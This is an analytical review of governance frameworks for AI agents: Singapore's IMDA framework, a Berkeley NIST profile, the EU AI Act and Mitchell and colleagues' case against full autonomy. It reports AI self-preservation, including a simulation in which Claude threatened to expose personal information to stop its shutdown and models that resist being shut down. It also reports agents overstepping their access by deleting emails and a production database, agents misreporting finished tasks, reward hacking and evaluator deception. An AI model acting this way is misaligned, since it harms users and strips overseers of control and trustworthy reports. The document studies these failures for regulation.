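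Power may also concentrate in a few hands. The sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade use the term "coding elite" for the software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms behind much of modern life. Chan and colleagues expected agents to strengthen this group because building more agentic systems takes computing power and data that mostly large companies have, and because such systems can take over work that algorithms could not do before, such as running a business.

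The last category is harms that nobody has identified yet. This sounds like an admission of defeat, but Chan and colleagues name two mechanisms that could produce them:

- *Reward hacking* is when a system exploits the measure of its success. In the video game CoastRunners, a system that was supposed to win a boat race found that it could score more by driving in circles forever.
- *Instrumental goals* are goals that help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring money or avoiding being switched off. In 2022, researchers found that further training by reinforcement learning could make a language model express such goals more often. Chan and colleagues warned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

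Chan and colleagues repeatedly note that researchers had already studied systemic harm, disempowerment and concentrated power in connection with ordinary algorithms. They argue mostly that agency makes these harms larger and harder to trace. This is a reason to add to the older frameworks, but little reason to discard them.

### A continuation of work on automated decisions

Chan and colleagues describe their work as continuing research on automated decision-making, the use of algorithms to make decisions or enact policies without human intervention, for instance in courts, health care and public services. Many harms identified in that research apply directly to agents. They see two differences. An organisation that automates a decision usually specifies how to make it, while the user of an agent specifies a task and leaves the method open. Earlier researchers also paid little attention to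 systems that act over long periods in open-ended settings, because few were in public use.

Their remedies also draw largely on older methods. They want audits and, because those usually come after deployment, small trials and simulations beforehand. They would document agents with the same kinds of data and model records already proposed for other systems, and add "reward reports" on what a system appears to optimise. A stronger proposal is that society could set a threshold of agency and bar any system above it from sectors such as energy, finance, health care and criminal justice.

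*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) turns the idea of a threshold into a general limit. It argues against building any agent that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance, and finds that agents over which people keep some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Coding agents routinely write and run code, but whether one does so beyond such constraints depends on the permissions its user chose.

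One objection to this work is that it is technologically deterministic. Critics argue that researchers who prepare for more agentic systems treat them as inevitable, which excuses the companies building them and weakens the case for stopping them, and that these researchers neglect the social structures that shape a technology and its harms. Chan and colleagues answer that a person can campaign to ban some agents and still study how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. They concede that such study can make deployment look inevitable, and say only that careful framing helps a good deal.

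This part of the reply is somewhat weak, since researchers do not control how companies use their work. Chan and colleagues have a better answer on social structures, although they do not present it as one. Their forecast rests mainly on profit, military competition, prestige and weak regulation, all of which people can change. The only technical factor they list is that agency might emerge unplanned as models improve.

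### What has happened since 2023

Chan and colleagues expected companies to build appreciably more agentic systems by continuing to scale up existing methods. Systems did become more agentic, though it is debatable whether the methods stayed the same. In 2023, the example of a shopping agent was ACT-1, a product still in development that could "purportedly" find and buy an item online. In March 2026, CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) carried a statement that agents "can now work autonomously for hours", write and debug code, manage email and shop.

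They also predicted that companies under pressure to deploy would overcome the known limitations or ignore them, and both have happened. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted more than 200 of its user's emails, launched with limited security controls, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The coding agent that published an attack on a matplotlib volunteer resembles another system they worried about, one that uses manipulation or threats to get its way, though nobody has established whether a person ordered the attack.

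They saw no clear possibility of rules for agentic systems in the near future, which was too pessimistic, or perhaps just early. Governments have since begun to write guidance, including Singapore's framework and a Canadian guide to agentic AI, but Singapore's is voluntary.

So far there is little evidence for the society-wide harms. The 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues used are not evidence against them, because the collections those incidents come from record breakdowns between an agent and a person, and a slow loss of collective control would not show up in them.

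### Whose interests an agent serves

Chan and colleagues wrote about agentic systems in general and said little about the people who would instruct them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, covers these users. It defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations.

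Gabriel and colleagues' main addition is a fuller account of how an AI assistant can go wrong. They treat alignment as a relation among four parties (the assistant, the user, the developer and society), whereas it is often described as a relation between an AI system and its user. On their account, an assistant is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. A shopping assistant that steers its user toward the developer's own products favours the developer over the user. An assistant that reserves tables at five restaurants so that its user can decide at the last minute is also misaligned, even though it does exactly what the user wants, because it favours the user over everyone else.

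The restaurant example also shows a harm that an assessment of one assistant would probably miss. Restaurants can cope if only one person in a city has such an assistant, but if everybody has one, the restaurants face evenings of empty tables and start charging deposits, and users end up worse off too. Gabriel and colleagues therefore treat cooperation between assistants as a separate subject. They do the same for the relationship between user and assistant, including trust, emotional dependence and manipulation, and for the question of who gets access to a good assistant.

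This account extends the harm taxonomies, most of which record who suffers a harm but not whose interests the system was serving at the time. It helps less with measurement, because it depends on the word "disproportionately", and deciding how much an assistant may favour its own user over strangers requires a moral judgement that no test can provide.

### Singapore's framework and its parent

By 2026, public bodies and research centres were turning such arguments into instructions for organisations. Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI at the World Economic Forum on 22 January that year. It builds on the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), voluntary guidance from the country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). Both documents have four parts, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) shows that the January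 version has the same four parts as the May update. The table pairs each part of the 2020 framework with its closest match in the new one, though the matches are loose.

| 2020 | 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance structures | Make humans meaningfully accountable | Responsibilities now run along a chain from model developers and tool suppliers to deployers and users |
| Level of human involvement in decisions | Assess and bound the risks upfront | An organisation also limits which tools and data the agent can reach |
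| Operations management | Implement technical controls and processes | The emphasis moves from training data and models to access controls, testing of actions and monitoring |
| Stakeholder interaction and communication | Enable end-user responsibility | The advice concerns people who use agents |

In 2020, PDPC had organisations place a decision on a grid by the probability and severity of harm. An online shop's food recommendations were rated low in severity, so no person needed to check them. IMDA still combines likelihood with impact but lists more factors for each, such as the agent's autonomy and its access to sensitive data. Reversibility, which appeared in a footnote to the 2020 grid, is now one of the main factors. This change fits the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied.

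In one of the case studies, Dayos, a company that sells business automation, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, with a sample audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

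Most of the new material is about limits on agents. IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy in deciding how to do it. It advises organisations to block a forbidden tool outright, because an agent may disregard an instruction not to use it. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access and took down a cloud service. The rule on users' access would not have prevented this, but another rule, to give an agent only the access its task requires, might have.

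IMDA is also more sceptical of human oversight than it was in its previous framework. People who supervise a reliable system tend to stop checking it, and a reviewer who approves every proposal within two seconds probably isn't checking them. Organisations should therefore track how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide.

The May update, version 1.5, added systemic and multi-agent risks, according to IMDA's list of changes, which followed feedback from more than 60 companies. The new passage covers errors that spread from step to step, as when an agent invents an inventory figure and other processes reorder goods based on it. It also covers agents that work against each other, such as one that grants refunds to settle complaints quickly and another that blocks them to protect revenue.

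However, IMDA uses "systemic" more narrowly than Chan and colleagues do. It mostly means failures within and between agent systems, while they mean harm embedded in society. The two meanings overlap in one example, in which different companies' pricing agents watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without any instruction to collude. This resembles the rent-setting case, and it harms ordinary customers. An organisation that responds to the new passage only by checking its own agents for cascading errors will miss the societal harm that worried researchers in 2023.

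The long advice on training data no longer has a central place in IMDA's guidance. In 2020 PDPC explained how a dataset can misrepresent a population, and recommended testing a model on different demographic groups. It also recommended *counterfactual fairness testing*, in which a tester changes a sensitive attribute such as race or sex and checks that the decision stays the same. Part of this shift is reasonable, because many organisations that deploy agents build them on another company's model and have no access to its training data. Dropping the group tests is a greater loss, since a deployer can run them without that data. IMDA does not reject any of the earlier advice, and states that existing principles such as fairness continue to apply but "need to be translated in practice for agents".

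### Berkeley's profile and the NIST framework

The American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) summarises its two main components. The first is a set of four functions that an organisation repeats: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (identify the risks in context), Measure and Manage. The second is a list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is "fair, with harmful bias managed".

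NIST designed the framework so that others could adapt it through *profiles*, companion documents for a particular technology or sector. Its own profile for generative AI, from July 2024, covers twelve areas of risk and proposes more than 200 actions. In February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published a profile for agents, the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes the 67-page document in some detail.

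Madkour and colleagues keep the four functions and fill them with new content:

- Under Govern, they grade autonomy from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at the top two levels need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and a system for managing permissions by role.
- Under Map, they sort risks into seven categories, including discrimination, privacy, misuse and loss of control. The last includes agents that obtain resources and spread copies of themselves.
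- Under Measure, they want testers to compare a group of agents with single agents doing parts of the same task, because agents that are safe separately may cause harm together.
- Under Manage, they recommend that in some settings an organisation treat its agent as untrusted and confine it, whatever its apparent intentions.

The last recommendation goes well beyond Singapore's framework. Madkour and colleagues support it with evidence that advanced models can resist being shut down. This is stronger evidence than Chan and colleagues had in 2023, when models had mainly expressed a preference against being shut down in text. The profile also covers agents that deceive their evaluators more fully than Singapore's framework does, which makes it more useful to companies that develop frontier models, but possibly less useful to a business that wants to automate tasks such as invoicing.

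Madkour and colleagues wrote a companion document that leaves the parent framework in place, but they no longer treat the model as the thing to manage. In their view, frameworks built around models still largely apply to agents but may be insufficient once tools, other agents and the surrounding infrastructure are involved. They concede that many methods for measuring these risks are immature, particularly for long-term harm. An organisation therefore has to do research to comply with much of the Measure function.

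### Do the extensions neglect unequal effects?

A critic from the fairness tradition could accept everything in these two frameworks and still object to their balance. Most of the new material is about permissions, identity and security. Much less of it is about whether an agent treats some groups worse than others, or about giving the people it affects a say.

The complaint fits official American work on agents especially well. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a January 2026 request by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for public information about agent security. The following month the Center launched a larger programme, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides into three pillars: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. None of the three is about unequal effects.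 *AI Security Priorities* (2026) has the same emphasis. It says a risk framework for agents should include firm limits on autonomy and records that an auditor can trace from end to end, though a security research agenda can't be expected to focus on discrimination.

Singapore's two frameworks allow a closer comparison because each contains a case study on hiring. The 2020 case is pymetrics, which assessed job applicants. It applied the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, the 80% check that auditors of hiring tools commonly use:

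selection rate of the protected group / selection rate of the majority group ≥ 0.8

If the model picked 50 of 100 men, it had to pick at least 40 of 100 women. The company ran this test before using a model and checked the results on real applicants afterwards. The 2026 case is X0PA, whose agents work through several stages of recruitment. Its safeguards are human approval of shortlists and final selections, an explanation for each score, and training that warns recruiters about candidates with unusual careers. IMDA does not mention any comparison between groups.

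These are only two companies, and X0PA may well run such comparisons without IMDA mentioning them. Still, the change in what counts as good practice is noticeable. The four-fifths rule is crude, but it can reveal a pattern across hundreds of applicants that a recruiter approving one shortlist at a time could easily miss.

Defenders of the extensions can fairly reply that restricting an agent's permissions protects people. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* describes how an attacker who hijacks an agent can steal confidential information and use it to damage the user's finances or reputation and to find further victims. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list could not have done so without permission to change other members' bookings. Security measures of this kind protect third parties who do not know the agent exists, and they protect every group at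 once.

Defenders can add that both frameworks address fairness. IMDA includes "biased or unfair actions" among its five types of risk, and gives hiring, grants and the choice of suppliers as examples. Madkour and colleagues list discrimination amplified by feedback loops, and suggest using other AI systems to monitor an agent's behaviour for emerging bias.

The reply works for agents that exceed their authority, but not for an agent that treats people unequally while staying within its permissions. Suppose the Dayos agent needs three attempts to understand a password request from an employee who writes imperfect English, and one attempt for everyone else. Each request is low in severity and any mistake is easy to correct, so each belongs in the tier that runs without an engineer. Shelby and colleagues would call this a quality-of-service harm, with increased labour for those employees. The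 fortnightly audit could find it, but only if somebody told the reviewer to compare groups of employees.

The critic's case on participation is stronger against Singapore's framework than against the Berkeley profile. In 2020, PDPC suggested that organisations consider who was most vulnerable to a system and how to get feedback from those affected. The corresponding part of Singapore's new framework is about users, and the organisations that shaped the update were companies. The Berkeley profile builds on the NIST framework, which already calls for processes through which affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, so these provisions apply to anyone who uses the two together.

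Some of the security work would help here too. Someone harmed by an agent cannot complain without knowing whose agent it was, and IMDA's rules on identity and logging would let an organisation find out, though the organisation would still have to offer somewhere to complain. Adding a complaints channel and a comparison between groups to either framework would take a few paragraphs, so the criticism seems right about the current editions but not a reason to give up on extending the older frameworks.

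Such additions would not address one kind of inequality. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) examines the differences in power and opportunity that arise when some people have capable agents and others have poor ones or none. Madkour and colleagues include this among their risks, while PDPC set unequal access aside in 2020 as a subject for separate study. A fairness test compares the people a system deals with. If a landlord's agent negotiates rent with tenants who have no agents, it may treat them all the same way, and they may all pay more than they would with agents of their own.

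## The view that agents break the frameworks' central assumptions

Adding provisions to an older framework helps only if its basic method still works, and a third group of researchers doubts that it does for agents. In most older frameworks, an assessor examines a system, records its purpose, checks how it makes decisions and works out which organisation has which duties. These researchers argue that agents can undermine each of these steps.

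### Four assumptions and the agents that violate them

An assessment of an AI system stays useful only while the system stays much the same. The Claude agent that ran a vending business changed as customers gradually talked it into charging nothing. Moving an agent to a new setting can make an assessment just as unreliable. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO". The business did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but in the offices of the Wall Street Journal it ordered live fish, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ended up more than $1,000 down.

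An assessor also has to know a system's purpose, because it determines which harms to look for. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents. Few legal duties may apply to it until somebody connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, which requires no change to the model.

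Many older methods also need a single decision that somebody can examine. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes a fraud detection system that gives a payment a risk score of 0.72. The threshold for human review is 0.75, so the payment goes through. If it turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator can ask whether the model scored it properly and whether the threshold was sensible. Now suppose an agent handles the payment by splitting the job among other agents, which call outside services and report back. Solozobov identifies three "structural breaks" in such systems:

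- Decision diffusion: no single step contains the decision.
- Evidence fragmentation: the records of what happened are scattered.
- Responsibility ambiguity: it is unclear who had authority over the outcome.

Solozobov compares four kinds of system using a record with six parts, including the context of a decision, its logic and any human override. A system of fixed rules fills five of the six parts completely by design. A mixture of rules and machine learning fills them only partially, machine learning alone does worse, and an agent fills none. The comparison is a desk analysis using his own scheme, which he developed for fraud detection and compliance and did not test on the logs of working agents. He also proposes extensions to repair the breaks, so he is less pessimistic than a score of zero suggests.

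Testers also cannot check every possible route to a decision in advance. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, note that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps can take up to *kⁿ* paths. With ten tools and six steps, that is a million paths. An agent would never take most of them because they are pointless, so a tester can still learn a lot from a sample, but the sample may miss an important path.

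The last assumption is that everyone involved keeps a stable role. Usually a provider builds the system and a deployer uses it. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a deployer that takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. This deployer has built most of what makes the system an agent. Agents that look for new tools while running also bring in tool suppliers with whom nobody has a contract. Roles must be identified before a framework can assign duties by role, which is a separate question from who should answer for the results.

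### How the EU AI Act classifies an agent

The European Union's AI Act provides a detailed test of this argument because all four assumptions matter to it. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers modelled it on EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys, medical devices and pressure vessels. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers tacitly assumed that AI systems have clear boundaries when they go into use, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that people can divide responsibility between clearly defined roles. The researchers accept that these assumptions may work for many conventional systems.

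Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

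Classification therefore depends much more on a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider specifies, than on the underlying technology. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent that screens CVs must meet the full set of high-risk duties, while one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency rules.

This could let the provider of a general-purpose agent avoid high-risk classification by writing "not for recruitment" in the terms of service, while customers use the agent however they like. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would largely prevent this. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably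 foreseeable. This seems a sensible way to handle unknown purposes, and it did not require a new theory of agents.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a *conformity assessment*, which documents that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. For most systems in the eight areas, providers do this themselves. They need a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which in outline means:

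a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan

AND

(the change affects compliance with the requirements OR it alters the intended purpose).

Any other company that makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. Changes that the original provider specified and documented in advance do not count.

### A recruitment agent that changes in use

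In an invented example, an agent reads CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews and drafts rejection letters. It has access to an applicant database, a calendar and email, and it remembers recruiters' feedback. The provider assesses it with these tools and an empty memory, and an employer starts using it in January. The table applies Nannini and colleagues' distinctions and the Act's rules on changing a system's purpose.

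| What changes | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| The agent starts checking the calendar before it ranks anyone, as it sometimes did in testing | No substantial modification, because the provider had documented and tested this behaviour |
| The provider retrains the model on recruiters' decisions | Possibly a substantial modification, unless the provider planned the retraining in the original assessment |
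| The agent's memory of recruiters' feedback gradually lowers the ranking of people with career breaks | Unclear |
| The employer adds a web search tool, and the agent starts reading applicants' social media posts | Probably a substantial modification if the assessment did not cover such a tool and its use affects compliance; the employer would then become a provider |
| The employer also uses the agent to monitor the performance of its staff | Probably a substantial modification if the provider assessed it only for recruitment; the employer would again become a provider |

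The memory case is the difficult one. Suppose the agent shortlists 30% of applicants with career breaks in January, and the rate falls by one percentage point a month to 18% the following January. If 200 such people apply each month, chance alone will typically move the monthly rate by about three points, so a provider that compares each month only with the previous one won't be able to tell the decline from noise. The provider will see the large drop if it kept the figure for the first January, but it still won't be able to say on which day the agent became a different system.

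The Commission's guide to EU product rules, known as the Blue Guide, does not help much. It treats a software change as creating a new product if three conditions hold:

- The change alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the original risk assessment did not anticipate.
- The hazard has changed or the risk has increased.
- Somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

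The recruitment agent arguably meets the first two conditions, but nobody has released anything. The Commission wrote the test for software updates, which have a date and a version number. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

The AI Act's own definition has no such third condition, which makes it easier to apply to drift. It does require that the change was not foreseen in the original assessment, and the meaning of "foreseen" is unsettled. The provider may have written in January that memory could affect rankings. If that counts as foreseeing the bias against career breaks, a vague warning will be enough to avoid reassessment after almost any change, but if it doesn't, providers may have to reassess agents with memory constantly. A limit on how far the rankings may move would presumably be a sensible middle ground, but the Commission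 has not yet addressed the question.

### Untraceable drift and the inventory

Nannini and colleagues conclude from this that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently be sold lawfully in the EU. A provider has to show that its system stays within the behaviour it assessed. A provider that cannot detect departures from that behaviour cannot show that human oversight is effective, that the system has remained accurate and robust, or that its logging and monitoring are adequate, all of which the Act requires.

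The argument seems sound, but it applies only to agents that drift in ways the provider cannot trace, which are fewer than the headline suggests. An agent may adapt as long as somebody can see how. Nannini and colleagues want providers to save versions of an agent's memory, tools and rules at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the original baseline, and reassess it when it moves too far. For the recruitment agent, that would mean keeping the January figures and a copy of the memory. If people with career breaks began to rank lower, an engineer could restore the January memory, rerun the same CVs and see whether the memory was the cause.

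Nannini and colleagues acknowledge, however, that nobody has published mature methods for evaluating drift when several agents work together. They also cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. Providers therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of its work and have to check the database or the mailbox itself.

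Their broader remedy is an inventory. Instead of starting with how an agent works inside, the provider lists every external action it can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it can affect. The provider then goes through the tools one by one and asks four questions:

1. Does the tool process personal data?
2. Does it interface with a connected device, such as a smart meter?
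3. Does it publish or moderate content on a platform?
4. Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as health or finance?

Each "yes" points to another EU law. For the recruitment agent, data protection law applies to both the applicant database and the email account, and the list of affected people includes every applicant who receives a rejection letter. When the employer adds web search, it has to answer the questions again, and it will probably notice that the agent can now read things applicants never submitted.

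This method works well for an agent with a fixed set of tools. It also fits the advice to limit an agent's permissions outside the model, since an agent without access to web search cannot end up using it. The method works much less well for an agent that finds its own tools. As Nannini and colleagues concede, the conformity assessment then describes a set of tools that the agent may no longer use. The suppliers of those tools fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories, so the provider cannot easily make them cooperate.

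### The reply that the Act already covers agents

Defenders of the Act can point out that its drafters expected systems to change, since it defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Nannini and colleagues agree that agents meet every part of the definition. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also says that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) adds that the Act regulates both an agent and its underlying model, in different chapters.

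Osmond and Jego think the definition of an agent is part of the problem. They compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks with the documentation of six companies that develop agents, and found that legal definitions often miss how agents work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, for example, reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents, although a single model with tools can act on the world. The G7 concentrates on the most advanced models, but in Osmond and Jego's sense, an older model that can alter a database in a loop has a lot more agency than a powerful model that only writes text, which has none. They also reject the idea of levels of autonomy. In their view, a system becomes an agent when its structure changes from producing one output to running in a loop with tools.

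The point about advanced models is a good one, because a regulator who looks only at the model will miss the permissions it has been given. The objection to levels is less convincing. Two agents can run in identical loops while only one asks for approval before each purchase, and that difference matters a great deal to the person paying.

Their argument also contains a tension. They criticise the Act because an agent's intermediate steps are "inherently unforeseeable" by its developer. But they answer the concern in British guidance about agents with overly broad purposes by saying that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit what it can do. Both claims can be true if a developer can predict the range of possible steps but not the individual ones. In that case, a provider can assess the range, which is roughly what the inventory does.

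Still, a definition settles only whether the Act applies, not whether a provider can comply. The Act's duties give the defenders better support, as they include continuous risk management, monitoring after sale, and human oversight that matches the system's autonomy. The Act also deals with changing roles better than Osmond and Jego suggest. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, under an amendment adopted in 2026, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, which many providers will presumably do.

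Accuracy is harder to assess when a task has no correct answer to check against. A bank can compare a credit-scoring model's predictions with known outcomes, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a simulation in which Claude had a broad business goal and learned from company emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. Measuring progress toward the goal would not have detected this, because the problem was how Claude pursued it. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's robustness requirement comes closest to covering such behaviour, though they doubt that providers can easily meet it.

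The assumptions about purpose and roles look repairable, and lawmakers have started to repair them. The assumption that a system stays fixed looks harder to repair, at least for agents that build up memory or find new tools without anyone tracking the changes.

### The position in December 2026

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have tied the start of these duties to the availability of standards and other compliance tools. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, replaced that link with fixed dates and adopted the amended package in June 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October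 2026, therefore lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

Other parts of the AI Act already apply. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots and other interactive systems must now tell users they are dealing with AI. The Commission's AI Office can also enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and providers of the most advanced models have to address risks such as loss of human control. A recruitment agent sold today may therefore have to disclose that it is an AI, but its provider doesn't yet need a conformity assessment. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April that the law already barred untraceable drift. After the postponement, their claim is better read as a warning about what providers will have to show in a year.

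Technical standards are meant to show providers how to comply. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard* is presumed to meet the matching requirement once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. When Nannini and colleagues wrote, only one of the seven main standards, on quality management, had completed its public enquiry, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026. The drafts also don't cover groups of agents that delegate to each other, memory that builds up between sessions, or tools that an agent discovers for itself, so a provider that follows every standard will still have to work out its own approach to the recruitment agent's memory.

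There is little official guidance on agents. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification help, but they arrived after a legal deadline of February 2026. The Act also requires guidance on substantial modification but sets no date for it. Nannini and colleagues found that agents were not on the agenda, and they quote the Commission as calling its own thinking on agents "only preliminary". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), in November 2026 members of the Act's Advisory Forum were still discussing agents as one possible topic for future advice. Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026, but that guidance concerns data protection law.

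In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, nevertheless praises the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI bots. She also points to agents that had escaped their environments and deceived people that summer.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, opposes developing agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. It describes five levels of system. At the first, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program; at the third, it picks tools; and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code. The paper argues that the risks to people grow as they give up more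 control at each level, and that the most serious are risks to human life.

One of their examples is from 1980, when American warning systems falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people compared different warning systems and found that their readings didn't match. With a fully autonomous system, there might have been nobody able to make that comparison.

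The failed assumptions strengthen this case. An inventory works when somebody can list an agent's tools, but an agent that can write and run any code can make new ones. Its provider can then no longer say what it might do, whom it might affect or which laws apply. The remedy proposed by Nannini and colleagues therefore stops working at roughly the top level, although they do not call for a ban.

One of several good replies is that the level of autonomy is only a rough guide to danger. An agent that can write any code on an isolated computer, with no network access or valuable data, can do little harm. The Cursor agent that erased PocketOS's production database needed only an access token with too many permissions. On this view, regulators should restrict what agents can access rather than their ability to write code.

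It is also unclear what a ban on developing "fully autonomous" agents would forbid, since a user can often remove a coding agent's limits by changing a setting. The user would then have a fully autonomous agent that the developer may never have built. A rule about deployment, such as a ban on unrestricted code execution in live hospital systems, would be easier to write and enforce.

Mitchell and colleagues prefer partly autonomous agents, but this alternative also depends on humans having real control. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that human overseers can become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. If human control is often nominal, partly autonomous agents are more dangerous than the comparison suggests. This is a reason to improve controls on all agents, but not to remove those that remain.

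Finally, a ban would give up some benefits, since people cannot approve every step of work that is very fast or very long. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents under partial human control can provide much of the benefit at lower risk. That is plausible for office work such as recruitment, where waiting an hour for approval does little harm, but less clear for defending a network against an automated attack, where a person may be too slow to help. The case for a ban is strongest where an agent can run unrestricted code, reach systems that people depend on, and keep running when somebody tries to stop it.

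## Whether to assess the model or the whole deployment

If an agent's access matters more than its ability to write code, an assessor has to look at more than the model. The same model can draft a reply about a refund for a clerk to check, or it can issue the refund itself. Which of these it can do depends on the *deployment configuration*, which is the set of tools, permissions, memory and approval points an agent is given for a particular use. Incidents such as the erasure of the PocketOS database suggest that the configuration often determines how much damage a mistake does.

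Harm can also arise when every tool works properly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing events and sending email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but its email to colleagues about the change mentions the appointment. The agent needed to read the calendar and send an email, but the harm came from letting private details flow from one tool to the other. Without the email tool, the same model could not have told the colleagues anything.

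### Models or deployments

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sets out the case for concentrating on models. A developer's tests and safeguards can reduce the risk in every later use, especially from misuse, and some outputs may be so harmful in themselves that the model is the most efficient place to stop them. Another argument is practical, since a few companies supply the models for a huge number of deployments, and most of the organisations that run those deployments could not retrain a model.

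The essay leans toward the critics, who say that constraining models holds back useful applications and prevents little harm. It compares the focus on models with the response to Hurricane Katrina. After the levees broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths of nearly 1,400 people. Similarly, developers have trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but this training has become less effective over long conversations, a problem that a test of single answers would miss.

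Testing a model can show that it is dangerous almost anywhere, for instance because it helps anyone write malicious software on request. Such a test cannot establish that a particular deployment is safe, because the tester does not know what the model will be able to read, send or delete. Anyone claiming that an agent is safe to use therefore has to assess the deployment, and the harder question is how much of the agent's surroundings to include.

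### Five traps, applied to an agent

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five ways an analysis can include too little. Computer scientists routinely define a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore what surrounds it. This makes software reusable, but Selbst and colleagues argue that it fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of courts and employers rather than of the tools they use.

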